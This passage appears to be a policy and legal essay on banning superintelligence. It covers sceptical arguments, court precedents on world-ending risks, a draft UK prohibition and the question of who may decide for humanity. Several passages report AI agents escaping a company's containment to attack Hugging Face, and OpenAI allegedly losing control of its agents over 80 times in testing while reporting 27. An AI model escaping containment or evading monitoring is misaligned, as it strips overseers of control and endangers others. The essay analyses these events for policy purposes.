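"AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known sceptical case. They think AI may be as important as electricity or the internet, but that people will adopt and control it in much the same way. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, banks and courts to be slow to let AI make dangerous decisions too, partly because the law already makes them careful. Society would have time to notice and correct failures.

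Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the assumption that a more intelligent system will necessarily escape human control. They argue that what matters is power, meaning the ability to change the world, and that people decide how much of it to give a machine. People can limit a machine's access, audit its actions and require approval for dangerous steps, as companies already do with employees and software. The paper-clip machine would have to gain enormous power without ever showing, in a less important job, that it took instructions absurdly literally.

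Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think a ban would probably make things worse. It would be hard to enforce without concentrating AI in a few companies or governments, and a society that relied on keeping a technology out of everyone's hands would be badly prepared when somebody got it anyway. They prefer resilience, which means better defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, more incident reporting, and research that reduces uncertainty. These measures would help whether or not superintelligence was near. They have also argued that governments should not base policy on estimates of the risk of extinction, because there are no past extinctions by AI to count and no tested theory from which to calculate the odds.

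Other sceptics doubt that AI will improve itself explosively. Rendall and colleagues, who fear that it might, cite the philosopher David Thorstad as one of the strongest critics of this idea. Thorstad argues that each improvement may be harder to find than the last, so even an AI that could do research without tiring would get diminishing returns.

Slow adoption in hospitals and banks does little to reduce the danger if it arises inside AI companies, which adopt their own products as soon as those products work. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of a feedback loop may already be visible, because AI engineering now depends so much on AI coding agents. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* supports their view. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October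 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Thorstad's diminishing returns may still set in, but they had not yet slowed Anthropic.

The Hugging Face incident also casts some doubt on the claim that ordinary security will be enough, because the agents escaped from a company that had strong reasons to contain them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that it was an ordinary security failure, and that companies learn from those. The incident is consistent with both views, but it would count more clearly against theirs if similar escapes continued after companies had spent a few years trying to prevent them.

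Their argument about probabilities favours inaction less than it may seem to. If nobody can estimate the chance of extinction, nobody can say that it is negligible, and Sunstein's principle was designed for catastrophic risks without known probabilities. Sunstein would still have to explain why the principle covers AI but not an alien invasion. That explanation has to come from evidence about real systems, such as the escapes and the monitoring failures, and from how far that evidence can be extended to systems that don't exist yet.

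The disagreement has narrowed since the essay appeared. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint article with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years and may kill everyone. The two sides agreed that AI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed a strong form of artificial general intelligence in the near future. They also agreed that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor did not endorse a ban, but a government that followed their recommendation would collect much of the evidence it needed to decide on one.

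## Would courts accept a danger to everyone as a legal ground?

Judges have so far refused to stop projects over fears that they would destroy the world. They would probably be much more willing to uphold a ban that a legislature passed over the same fears. A plaintiff who wants a project stopped has to show that the danger is real and that a judge, rather than a government, should deal with it. But a developer challenging a ban has to show that legislators went too far, and judges often defer to legislators' predictions about danger.

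### Black holes in Honolulu and Karlsruhe

The nearest precedents concern the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva run by the European physics laboratory CERN. Some theories predicted that its collisions might create microscopic black holes. Most physicists expected these to evaporate at once, but a few critics feared that one might survive, grow and swallow the Earth. Two private individuals, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner, sued CERN and several US agencies to stop the collider.

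In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the suit for lack of jurisdiction. According to Ashley Tan, who described the case for a Michigan law review, the government had also argued that Sancho lacked standing, the legal right to bring a case, because he had no injury personal to him: the collider would have to destroy the entire world to affect him. But the Supreme Court held in *FEC v. Akins* (1998) that people can sue over an injury that many others share, provided it is concrete. Under that rule, the fact that a factory threatened to poison everyone, rather than one street, would not by itself prevent people from suing.

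The Ninth Circuit affirmed the dismissal in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010) without relying on the government's argument. The judges required "some credible threat of harm" and found only speculative fear. They added that Wagner would have lost even if he had shown a credible threat, because the United States was an observer on CERN's council and had no control over the collider. Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009), which filed a brief for a group of physicists, pointed out that the US paid only a tenth of the cost, so withdrawing the money would not have stopped the project.

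A plaintiff who sued an American AI company would not have that last problem, because an American court could give orders to the company building the system. The remaining difficulty would be showing that harm was likely enough. In 2006 a federal appeals court let an environmental group sue over a pesticide that gave each member a lifetime skin-cancer risk of about 1 in 200,000, because two to four of its nearly half a million members could be expected to develop the disease. Three years later the Supreme Court cast doubt on that reasoning by requiring such groups to name the members who face harm. Mank (2010), in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute*, expected the later decision to matter most in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and had been unusually generous to plaintiffs in cases about official procedure. He thinks a "realistic threat" of harm would be a better test.

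The Supreme Court made an exception where the challenged activity affects every member of the group. Extinction fits that exception because anyone who sued would be among the victims. A plaintiff would therefore not have to predict who would die, but would still have to convince a judge that the risk is substantial.

Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010), took the legal question more seriously but still rejected the case. The complainant was a German living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN. She argued that her constitutional right to life required Germany, as a member of CERN, to press for a limit on the collider's energy.

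The judges held that the greater the possible harm to life, the less likely it has to be before the state must act. A scientific project may go ahead only if current science practically rules out harm "of apocalyptic proportions". If scientists discuss an intelligible way in which such harm could happen, or cannot fully rule it out, the state must take suitable precautions, and must hold back if it is taking part in the project. But it need not disprove every imaginable danger. The judges thought people in a technological society have to live with some uncertainty, since basic research would otherwise be almost impossible.

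The complaint failed because the woman was "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about", as *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) translates the court's words. Even the scientists who shared her fears claimed only that nobody had refuted their models. The judges did not count it against her that the disaster she feared would kill everyone else too.

A complaint about superintelligence would fit these German principles better than hers did, because many AI researchers describe how people could lose control of it and think this could well happen. However, the court finds a breach only when the state has done nothing or its measures are wholly inadequate. The German government could point to the duties that the EU's AI Act places on providers of the most capable models. Even if the court found those duties inadequate, it could order better precautions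 rather than a ban.

### How would a judge weigh the loss of everything?

In *The Black Hole Case*, Johnson (2009) worked out what an American judge could do if a collider case got past these preliminaries. The plaintiffs would ask for a preliminary injunction, an order to stop until the trial is over. Under one version of the test, they must raise "serious questions" and show that the balance of hardship tips sharply in their favour. The hardships are easy to compare, since delaying an experiment is less harmful than destroying the planet. But a judge with perhaps ten days to prepare cannot tell whether the questions are serious.

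The Supreme Court had already narrowed this route in *Winter v. NRDC* (2008) by holding that plaintiffs seeking a preliminary injunction must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. A judge who was convinced that there was a 10 per cent chance of extinction might therefore have to refuse the injunction. The standard works well enough for disputes about trademarks or timber, but it is far too demanding when the harm is human extinction.

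Expert witnesses wouldn't help much in a lawsuit claiming that a particle collider could destroy the Earth. American judges screen scientific testimony partly by asking whether anyone can test the theory and whether other scientists accept it. The only way to confirm this theory is to run the collider, and acceptance by other physicists is weak evidence when the complaint is that physicists have misjudged the risk of their own experiment.

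Johnson then tries cost-benefit analysis. Judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. Richard Posner, another judge, applied this approach to an earlier collider on Long Island. Assuming a 1 in 10 million chance of disaster each year, he calculated a net loss of $100 million over ten years. Johnson replaced Posner's guesses about the value of a life and the benefits of the research with others no less plausible, and the loss became a gain of $1.1 billion. The dollar value assigned to extinction also depends almost entirely on the method used to calculate it.

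| How to value the loss of humanity | Result |
|---|---|
| $50,000 per living person, doubled to allow for future people (Posner) | $600 trillion |
| $5 million per living person | $30 quadrillion |
| $129,000 per year of life, for six billion people until the Sun destroys the Earth | $3.87 septillion |
| American accident law, if death is instant and no relatives survive | $0 |

The figure of zero damages for human extinction has a real basis in American accident law, which generally awards nothing for death itself. Relatives can claim for their own loss, and the estate can claim for any suffering before death, but a quick extinction would leave no relatives and cause little suffering.

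Johnson concludes that judges should stop trying to assess the physics and assess the physicists instead. A judge can ask how new the safety argument is, whether its authors may have made mistakes, whether loyalty to the group has discouraged doubt, and who stands to gain. CERN did badly on several of these points. Physicists first said that colliders were too weak to make black holes, then that any black holes would evaporate, and then, in 2008, based the case for safety partly on observations of certain stars. Everyone who wrote the two main papers behind that last argument had a connection with CERN. Johnson doubts that regulators would accept such an arrangement from a drug company. He left open whether the collider should stop, but thought that a court should decide. (It has since run for years without harming anyone.)

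This approach applies even better to AI companies than to physicists, because AI companies do much of their own safety testing and judges are used to reading internal emails and asking who ignored a warning. The same questions can embarrass plaintiffs, since campaign groups raise money by warning of the danger. The approach also has a limit that matters more for AI than Johnson allows. A judge who distrusts a company's assurance of safety can conclude that nobody has shown the system to be safe, but would need more evidence to find it dangerous.

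### A harm that everybody shares

Climate cases have required courts to say more about injuries that everyone shares. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland* (2024), four elderly women and an association of more than 2,000 older women complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. They argued that heatwaves kill older women in particular. The Court held that the association could bring the case but the four women could not.

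The judges reasoned that climate change affects everyone to some degree, so if being affected were enough, almost anyone could bring a case about a government's general policy. The European Convention on Human Rights does not allow people to sue on behalf of the public, so an individual must face especially intense effects and have a pressing need for protection. The women were vulnerable to heat but had not shown that they met this standard. The Court let the association sue because collective action may be the only realistic way to bring such a complaint, and because later generations bear the consequences of delay. By 16 votes to one, it then found that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life.

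This test is hard to apply to superintelligence. Extinction is uncertain but would hurt everyone equally, whereas climate change is certain and hurts some people much more than others. No effect is more intense than death, so either everybody meets the standard or nobody does, and a court worried about suits on behalf of the public would probably decide that nobody does. An association of worried citizens could not count on the Swiss precedent either. In *Cannavacciuolo v. Italy* (2025), a case about toxic waste near Naples, the Strasbourg court refused to extend the special rule for climate associations to other kinds of pollution.

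The Naples case does help individuals in another way. The Court found that a real and serious risk to people living near the dumps was enough to show that Italy had violated their right to life, although nobody could prove that the waste had made a particular resident ill. But the dumps already existed, and the Court could limit the case to people in identifiable towns.

The German constitutional court is more open to complaints about shared dangers than the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. In its 2021 climate ruling, it held that a person's own rights can be affected even when a great many other people are affected too. The Strasbourg court's reluctance is therefore a choice about the role of courts, since the fact that an injury is shared does not logically rule out individual complaints.

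Future people have even less access to courts. In 1993 the Philippine Supreme Court let a group of children sue over logging on behalf of generations yet unborn, but the children also had claims of their own. For *Protecting Future Generations* (2021), Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter surveyed 516 law professors in English-speaking countries. On average, the professors wanted the law to protect future generations more than three times as much as they thought it currently did, or about as much as it protects people alive today. Seventy-two per cent thought legal mechanisms were among the most predictable and feasible ways to influence the long-term future. The professors also generally saw a plausible legal basis for giving future generations standing in at least some cases.

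That is good evidence that academics take the idea seriously, but judges decide who has standing, and professors who care about the future may have been more likely to respond. Standing of this kind would also suit climate change better than extinction. A guardian can speak for people who will live on a hotter planet. But if the danger is extinction, the people the guardian represents will exist only if it does not happen, so a court would first have to accept that merely possible people can have legal interests.

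### Nuisance suits and a locked door

Public nuisance, an old doctrine of English and American law, deals with harms to a whole community, such as a blocked highway. In California, a private person can sue over a public nuisance only if it injured them in some special way, but officials can sue on everyone's behalf. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, used this power against OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns the attack on Hugging Face and the monitoring failures that preceded it.

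YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026) reports that California alleges OpenAI admitted to officials that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but publicly reported 27 incidents. The state wants the court to order an end to the alleged nuisance and impose penalties of $2,500 for each violation. An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of making deceptive claims about safety.

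Bonta's lawyers don't rely on danger to humanity. They dismiss talk of "science fiction fantasies" about rogue AI and call the attack an "entirely foreseeable" result of testing dangerous models carelessly. This is sensible, because they have a real victim and can ask for better containment without discussing extinction. Florida also pleaded public nuisance when it sued OpenAI in June, alongside negligence and consumer-protection claims, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). A win for either state would show that officials can go to court over a danger to the public at large, but neither case requires the court to accept any claim about humanity as a whole.

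Protesters have tried to justify breaking the law by citing the danger from AI. In February 2025 members of StopAI chained and locked the doors of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) reports that a jury convicted one of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, of trespass, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. Her sentence was 14 days less time served, or about a week. International Business Times UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) describes the retired teacher as the first person believed to have gone to jail for protesting against AI. The jury was not persuaded that fear of superintelligence justified the offence, according to ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026).

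A defendant who pleads necessity in California must show, besides a reasonable fear, that there was an emergency, that she had no adequate legal alternative, and that her act did not create a greater danger than the one it prevented. Locking a door for a few hours does little to delay superintelligence, and campaigners can lobby legislators instead. Juries are occasionally more generous. In 2008 an English jury acquitted six Greenpeace activists who had damaged the chimney of a coal power station, after they argued that they were protecting property around the world from climate change. But the acquittal did not make the power station illegal, and Kaufmyn's conviction likewise does not settle whether a legislature could ban what OpenAI is building.

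### Crimes without a named victim

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may coerce a person only to prevent harm to others. He applied this harm principle to "a definite risk of damage, either to an individual or to the public", so he did not require an injury or a named victim. The principle is still often the first objection to a ban on something that has not hurt anyone.

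Joel Feinberg gave the principle its most detailed modern form in *Harm to Others* (1984). He held that the more serious a possible harm is, the less probable it needs to be before the state may forbid the conduct, and that the state must weigh the value of the conduct against the risk. A small chance of killing everyone can therefore justify a prohibition if the chance is real and the benefits of the research do not outweigh it.

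Feinberg's theory gives less support to using the loss of future people as a legal ground. He defined harm as a wrongful setback to somebody's interests, and used the term "free-floating evils" for bad things that set back nobody's interests. He thought such evils could hardly ever justify a criminal law. On this view, a legislature can punish someone who risks killing everyone alive, but can add little to the sentence for the future people who would never be born.

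Endangerment offences put the harm principle into practice. Some, such as reckless endangerment in many American states, require the prosecutor to prove that the defendant put someone at risk. Others, such as drunk driving, cover a whole type of conduct because it is usually dangerous. Britain's Biological Weapons Act 1974 is the most useful precedent for a ban on superintelligence. It allows a life sentence for developing germs for hostile purposes, and the prosecutor does not have to prove that anybody fell ill or even that the germs left the laboratory.

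The criminal-law theorist Andrew von Hirsch warned against stretching such offences to cover remote harms, where the defendant's act is harmless unless other people later choose to do something worse. It is often unfair to blame one person for another's free choice. A ban on dangerous AI research is open to this objection if it is meant to prevent misuse. The objection is weaker if the ban is meant to prevent loss of control, because the AI system itself would cause the later harm and its makers could not so easily blame another person.

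### Code, vague words and lost property

In the United States, a developer challenging a ban would probably first argue that it violates freedom of speech. Federal appeals courts held around 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer code, because programmers use it to communicate. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), one of those courts upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs. The judges treated the order as a restriction on what the program did, which a legislature has more freedom to restrict than what the program expressed. The numbers inside an AI model determine what it does but communicate very little to a human reader, so a ban on training models should be easier to defend than a ban on publishing source code. Restrictions on research papers would be much harder to defend, so the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, which would restrict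 research on making training more efficient, is vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge.

American judges often accept predictions of danger in national security cases. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose its American market. The justices relied on the government's concern about what China might do with Americans' data, without requiring proof that China had already done so.

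One American judge has restrained speech explicitly because of a danger to everyone. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, and the government asked Judge Robert Warren to stop it. Warren granted the order. He thought that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously damage free speech, but that wrongly allowing publication "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". The case is a weak precedent, because the government dropped it when others published similar information, and no appeal court ruled on Warren's reasoning. The article was also eventually published without the catastrophe he feared. But the order had to meet a stricter test than most AI bans would, since American courts are more reluctant to stop publication in advance than to allow almost any other restriction on speech.

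Vagueness is a stronger ground for challenging such a law. A criminal law must give people fair notice of what it forbids. In 2015 the US Supreme Court struck down a rule that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury". The rule required judges to imagine a typical version of each crime and then estimate its danger. The Court did not object to laws that apply a standard of risk to what a defendant actually did. A definition of superintelligence as a system able to disempower humanity looks more like the rule the Court struck down, because a judge would have to imagine what the system could do in circumstances that have never arisen. A limit on training computation would avoid this problem.

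Developers could also object that a ban destroys their property. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the US Supreme Court let Kansas prohibit brewing without compensating a brewer whose business became almost worthless, because the state was preventing a use of property that it considered harmful. The British Parliament, by contrast, paid owners for the handguns they surrendered when it banned most handguns in 1997, after the Dunblane school massacre. A ban on superintelligence would require the least compensation if it came early, because companies would mainly lose expected profits, which the law protects less than existing property. An order to destroy existing models would be more vulnerable to a legal challenge.

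Scientists could also cite the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights against a ban, though the United States has signed but not ratified it. The Covenant obliges states to respect the freedom needed for scientific research. It also gives everyone a right to benefit from scientific progress, which a patient waiting for a cure could invoke. Governments may limit these rights by law to promote the general welfare, but an important purpose does not guarantee that a court will uphold the limit. In *Artavia Murillo v. Costa Rica* (2012), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled against Costa Rica's ban on IVF. The ban protected embryos absolutely, and the Court thought it burdened couples severely for a slight gain. However important the interest behind an AI ban sounds, it must still outweigh what the ban takes from identifiable people.

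### The European test and a British clause

European courts generally ask whether a measure that limits a right is suitable, necessary and proportionate. British judges divided this test into four questions in *Bank Mellat v. HM Treasury (No 2)* (2013), a case about sanctions meant to hinder Iran's nuclear programme. The first two are whether the aim is important enough to justify limiting a right and whether the measure is rationally connected to that aim. The other two are whether a milder measure could have been used without unacceptably compromising the aim, and whether the benefits outweigh the harm to the people affected.

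If Parliament enacted ControlAI's draft and a British laboratory challenged clause 14, which bans automated AI research, the laboratory would rely mainly on its right to property. It might also invoke freedom of expression, but that argument would be less persuasive because letting software run experiments is not obviously a form of expression.

#### Aim

The government would easily persuade a court that the prohibition has a legitimate aim. The purpose clause refers to preventing superintelligence, whose definition refers to damage to British security. The European Convention lists national security and public safety among the aims that can justify limiting expression, and it allows states to control property in the general interest, so judges would not have to decide whether humanity has interests of its own.

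#### Suitability

A measure is suitable if it contributes to its aim in some way. METR's estimate that AI assistance has sped up progress at Anthropic would help the government, because it suggests that automated research could bring superintelligence closer. The laboratory would reply that research done wholly abroad stays legal, so the work would move to California. That makes the clause weaker but not useless, because Britain has important AI laboratories and a country may ban a dangerous activity at home before others do. Laboratories could also evade the ban through perfunctory human approval. That gap is harder to defend, but judges rarely find a law unsuitable just because it has a gap.

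#### Necessity

The laboratory could suggest a licence, an on-site inspector, or a limit on the computing power used for automated research, and add that Britain had hardly tried such measures. In February 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that most British regulators check compliance after a product's release (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, contrasted this with medicines, which need approval first. If the law went straight from light supervision to a life sentence, a court could ask whether a measure in between would be enough.

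The government could answer that milder measures work only if inspectors can tell when research is becoming dangerous, and that the UK's AI Security Institute has found models increasingly hard to monitor. Parliament need not wait for a licensing system to fail if the failure could be irreversible. The clause also lets laboratories use AI in research if people approve each stage in advance. This argument would probably succeed as applied to the most advanced laboratories.

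It would have more trouble with everyone else. Clause 6 covers AI systems that, with material autonomy, design, train or optimise other AI systems, and even those that test specialised chips. Hospital researchers might let software try thousands of versions of a small tumour-spotting program and keep the best one. If nobody approved each material stage in advance, the researchers might be committing the offence, even though their program could not overpower the army.

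A judge might be able to protect the hospital without ruling against the clause. Clause 6 defines the banned objectives as ones that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible, and a better tumour detector would not. But the same clause orders the Home Secretary to designate all automated AI research, so a prosecutor could argue that Parliament had already decided to ban the hospital's work. The clause is also harder to interpret because the subsection that explains "material autonomy" refers to itself when it evidently means the one before. British judges must interpret laws compatibly with human rights where possible, so they would probably choose the reading that protects the hospital.

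#### Fair balance

Clause 14 lacks several safeguards found elsewhere in the draft. The official precautions against dangerous skills must impose burdens proportionate to the risk, and a developer who ignores them can plead a reasonable excuse. An emergency order lasts at most six months unless the Home Secretary renews it, and the Home Secretary must consider whether less restrictive measures would be enough. Clause 14 has no expiry date, no duty of review and no defence of reasonable excuse, yet its maximum penalty is life imprisonment. Judges need not impose the maximum, but the draft's list of sentencing factors, as worded, covers only the superintelligence offences and not automated research.

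The European Court of Human Rights allows general bans that cover some harmless cases. In *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013), it voted nine to eight to uphold Britain's ban on political advertising on television, largely because Parliament had carefully examined the alternatives. A superintelligence ban passed after long hearings with experts would therefore have a better chance of being upheld than the same text passed in a hurry.

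Danger to humanity could strengthen the case for a prohibition at this last stage, because a court that accepted a real risk of everyone's death would tolerate a heavy burden on laboratories. The court would be weighing the lives of people who have rights under the Convention. It would have little basis for also counting the value of the species, or of people who may never be born.

As drafted, clause 14 would probably survive a challenge from a leading AI company but could fail in a case like the hospital's. Parliament could make it much safer from challenge by confining it to research above a certain scale, adding a defence of reasonable excuse and requiring a fresh vote every few years. Even if a challenge succeeded, the clause would remain in force until ministers or Parliament changed it, because British judges can declare an Act of Parliament incompatible with human rights but cannot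 strike it down.

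## Who may decide on behalf of humanity?

No institution has a clear claim to decide for humanity whether superintelligence may be built. If Parliament banned it, a British court could consider whether the ban went too far, but not whether a body elected by British voters may decide for the other 99 per cent of humanity. Yet if nobody prohibits superintelligence, the first company able to build it decides for everyone.

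The problem of who may decide on behalf of humanity is smaller if each government restricts AI only within its own territory. A country already has the authority to close laboratories there, but it needs some further authority to close one in another country.

### A few companies

OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, but humanity did not choose OpenAI for that task. People who dislike a company's phones can buy different ones, but refusing to buy a superintelligence would not protect anyone from it.

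Few AI executives claim a right to decide alone. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, Baroness Cass quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying it would be a failure for "only the companies" to make all the judgment calls about how to build AI (Parallel Parliament, 2026). His remark leaves open who should decide whether to build it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed a declaration in Paris in November with six governments and several research and campaign groups. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Google, Meta and xAI were not on the list of signatories that Canada published.

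### One national parliament

Voters can dismiss legislators, which gives a parliament a better claim to decide for humanity than a company has. In the Lords debate, Lord Fairfax, who had help from ControlAI with his speech, asked the government to prevent superintelligence in Britain and push for an international ban. Lord Goldsmith wanted a ban "unless and until" people know how to control such a system. Lord Leong replied for the government that most AI should be regulated at the point of use. Lord Clement-Jones asked whether that gave developers a free pass, and Leong said ministers were still working out at which level to regulate.

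Baroness Harding proposed an inquiry like Mary Warnock's, which considered the ethics of human embryo research between 1982 and 1984. Warnock's committee recommended that scientists stop growing embryos after 14 days, and the rule has lasted about forty years. Harding argued that the AI Security Institute studies what models can do, but nobody is responsible for asking what they should do. Her precedent is encouraging, but scientists at the time could keep embryos alive for only a couple of days, so the limit barely restricted their work at first. An AI inquiry would have to set limits on capabilities that companies are spending billions to develop.

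In a September letter, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Sobel's bill and build "a coalition of the willing". Stan reported that the government said the bill was not the right approach. But the government has not ruled out every kind of ban. Twelve days after the letter, Narayan (2026) told the chair of a Commons committee that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration.

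By 30 November Burnham had accepted much of the campaigners' diagnosis. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) quotes him calling AI that builds itself without human control "a dangerous tipping point" and saying that elected governments must shape its future. He wants the G20 to agree on four guardrails under Britain's presidency next year. None is a ban, but one requires that AI do what people want and that people can step in when it goes wrong. Taken literally, that would forbid superintelligence until somebody solved the control problem.

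### Two great powers

The United States and China have about a fifth of the world's people and most of its leading AI companies, so a pact between them would restrain those most likely to build the prohibited capabilities. In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in less than two weeks of talks in Moscow to stop testing nuclear weapons anywhere except underground. More than a hundred other countries later joined. Hardly anyone questioned the right of the first three to make an agreement that spared the world fallout from their tests.

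According to The Express Tribune's *Trump says US will henceforth call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026), António Guterres told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that governments with the greatest AI capabilities have "the greatest responsibilities to humanity" and urged them to talk as the Americans and Soviets did during the Cold War. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) adds that he wanted them to share information about emerging dangers.

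President Trump told the same meeting that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He compared people who warn about AI to people who had warned about global warming, and said that whoever masters the technology first wins, according to Kovac (2026) in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*. Michael Kratsios, a White House official, had already said at the UN a year earlier that the United States "totally rejects" global AI governance, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*.

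Trump objected to international authority but still held talks with China. After he met Xi Jinping at a summit in September, the US government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026) reports that Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control". *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, November 2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement after the talks mentioned that agreement.

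This is still far from a ban, and "human control" does not specify which humans. A superintelligence that reliably obeyed one of these two governments would count as under human control, but it might frighten the rest of the world more than one that obeyed nobody.

### Willing states and the United Nations

A coalition of smaller countries has called for controls on frontier AI, but not for a ban. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries, together with the president of the European Commission. They want companies to test models before release, governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to consider creating an institution that could set standards and verify compliance. The United States and China did not join, according to *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme' as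 Amodei and Altman head* (Roytburg, 2026). The 20 countries have about 500 million people, and even with the whole European Union included, the signatories represent less than a tenth of humanity.

Countries that agree on a prohibition may still bind themselves, and they can put pressure on outsiders through trade. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026), who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants every country to exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. Aguirre also wants countries to halt work on AI that improves itself. Governments already keep unsafe cars and medicines out of their markets, and they do not claim to speak for humanity when they do so. Military force is different from trade pressure. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack, although Israel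 said it was preventing an atomic bomb.

Annas and colleagues thought only the United Nations could represent everyone. It has 193 member states, but it represents governments better than people. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 inhabitants, has the same vote in the General Assembly as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Countries with less than a tenth of the world's population could form a majority there. The Assembly also cannot order a country to close a laboratory.

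The Security Council can issue binding orders. In 2004 its 15 members required every country to outlaw attempts by terrorists and other private groups to acquire weapons of mass destruction. A similar resolution could require every country to stop companies from building superintelligence. But the 2004 resolution did not restrict governments' own arsenals, and any of the five permanent members could veto an order that affected its own programme. According to Aguirre, when the Council discussed AI on 23 September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked for cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents, which is much less than a prohibition.

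### People chosen by lot

A lottery could represent humanity without relying on governments. Of 1,000 people drawn at random from the whole world, about 178 would be Indian, 173 Chinese, 42 American and 8 British, and hardly any would own shares in an AI company.

Ireland put abortion, on which voters disagreed bitterly, to a Citizens' Assembly of 99 randomly chosen members. In 2017, 64 per cent of the Assembly voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reasons. In a referendum the following year, 66 per cent of voters removed the constitutional ban. The Assembly's vote was close to the referendum result, but the referendum gave the change its authority. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the climate proposals of 150 randomly chosen citizens "without filter", then dropped or weakened many of them.

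A world assembly of randomly chosen citizens would depend heavily on the experts who briefed it on superintelligence, and whoever picked the experts could influence the result. The assembly would also be slow. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". An assembly might therefore be more useful for deciding whether to keep a ban than for imposing one in an emergency.

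### Does a ban keep the choice open?

Supporters of a ban can argue that a company needs humanity's permission to build superintelligence, but a government doesn't need that permission to stop it. Building superintelligence may be irreversible, while a legislature can repeal a ban. Similarly, if four sisters inherit a house, one who wants to demolish it needs the others' agreement, but one who wants to leave it standing does not, because they can still demolish it later.

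The argument that a ban merely postpones the decision treats humanity as a single chooser and overlooks the people who die every day. A ban keeps the choice open for humanity, but not for a woman with two years to live whom a superintelligence might have cured, because other people will make the choice after her death. She is in the position of a sister who co-owns land and may need her share of its value for an operation.

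In a Commons debate in December 2025, Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP who wants an AI bill, cited AI-designed drugs for fibrosis and some cancers (Parallel Parliament, 2025). A narrow ban would spare these drugs. But Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI for what tomorrow’s AI* (2026) argues that the American bill would ban traits that, according to its sponsors, AI already in use has. If that is right, the bill would harm people who use AI now as well as people hoping for future cures.

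#### Would the poor lose most?

Poor people have the most to gain from cheap medicine, teaching and legal advice, so opponents can fairly say that a ban imposed by rich countries would hurt the poor most. Supporters reply that the poor often wait years for new technology anyway. Combination drugs transformed HIV treatment in rich countries from 1996, but ten years later most Africans who needed them still could not get them.

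That reply is weaker than it sounds. Suppose a cure would reach rich countries now and poor countries in ten years. A ten-year moratorium would make patients in poor countries wait 20 years. If governments used the moratorium to agree on sharing the technology, and cut the delay between rich and poor countries to two years, those patients would still wait 12 years, two years longer than without a moratorium.

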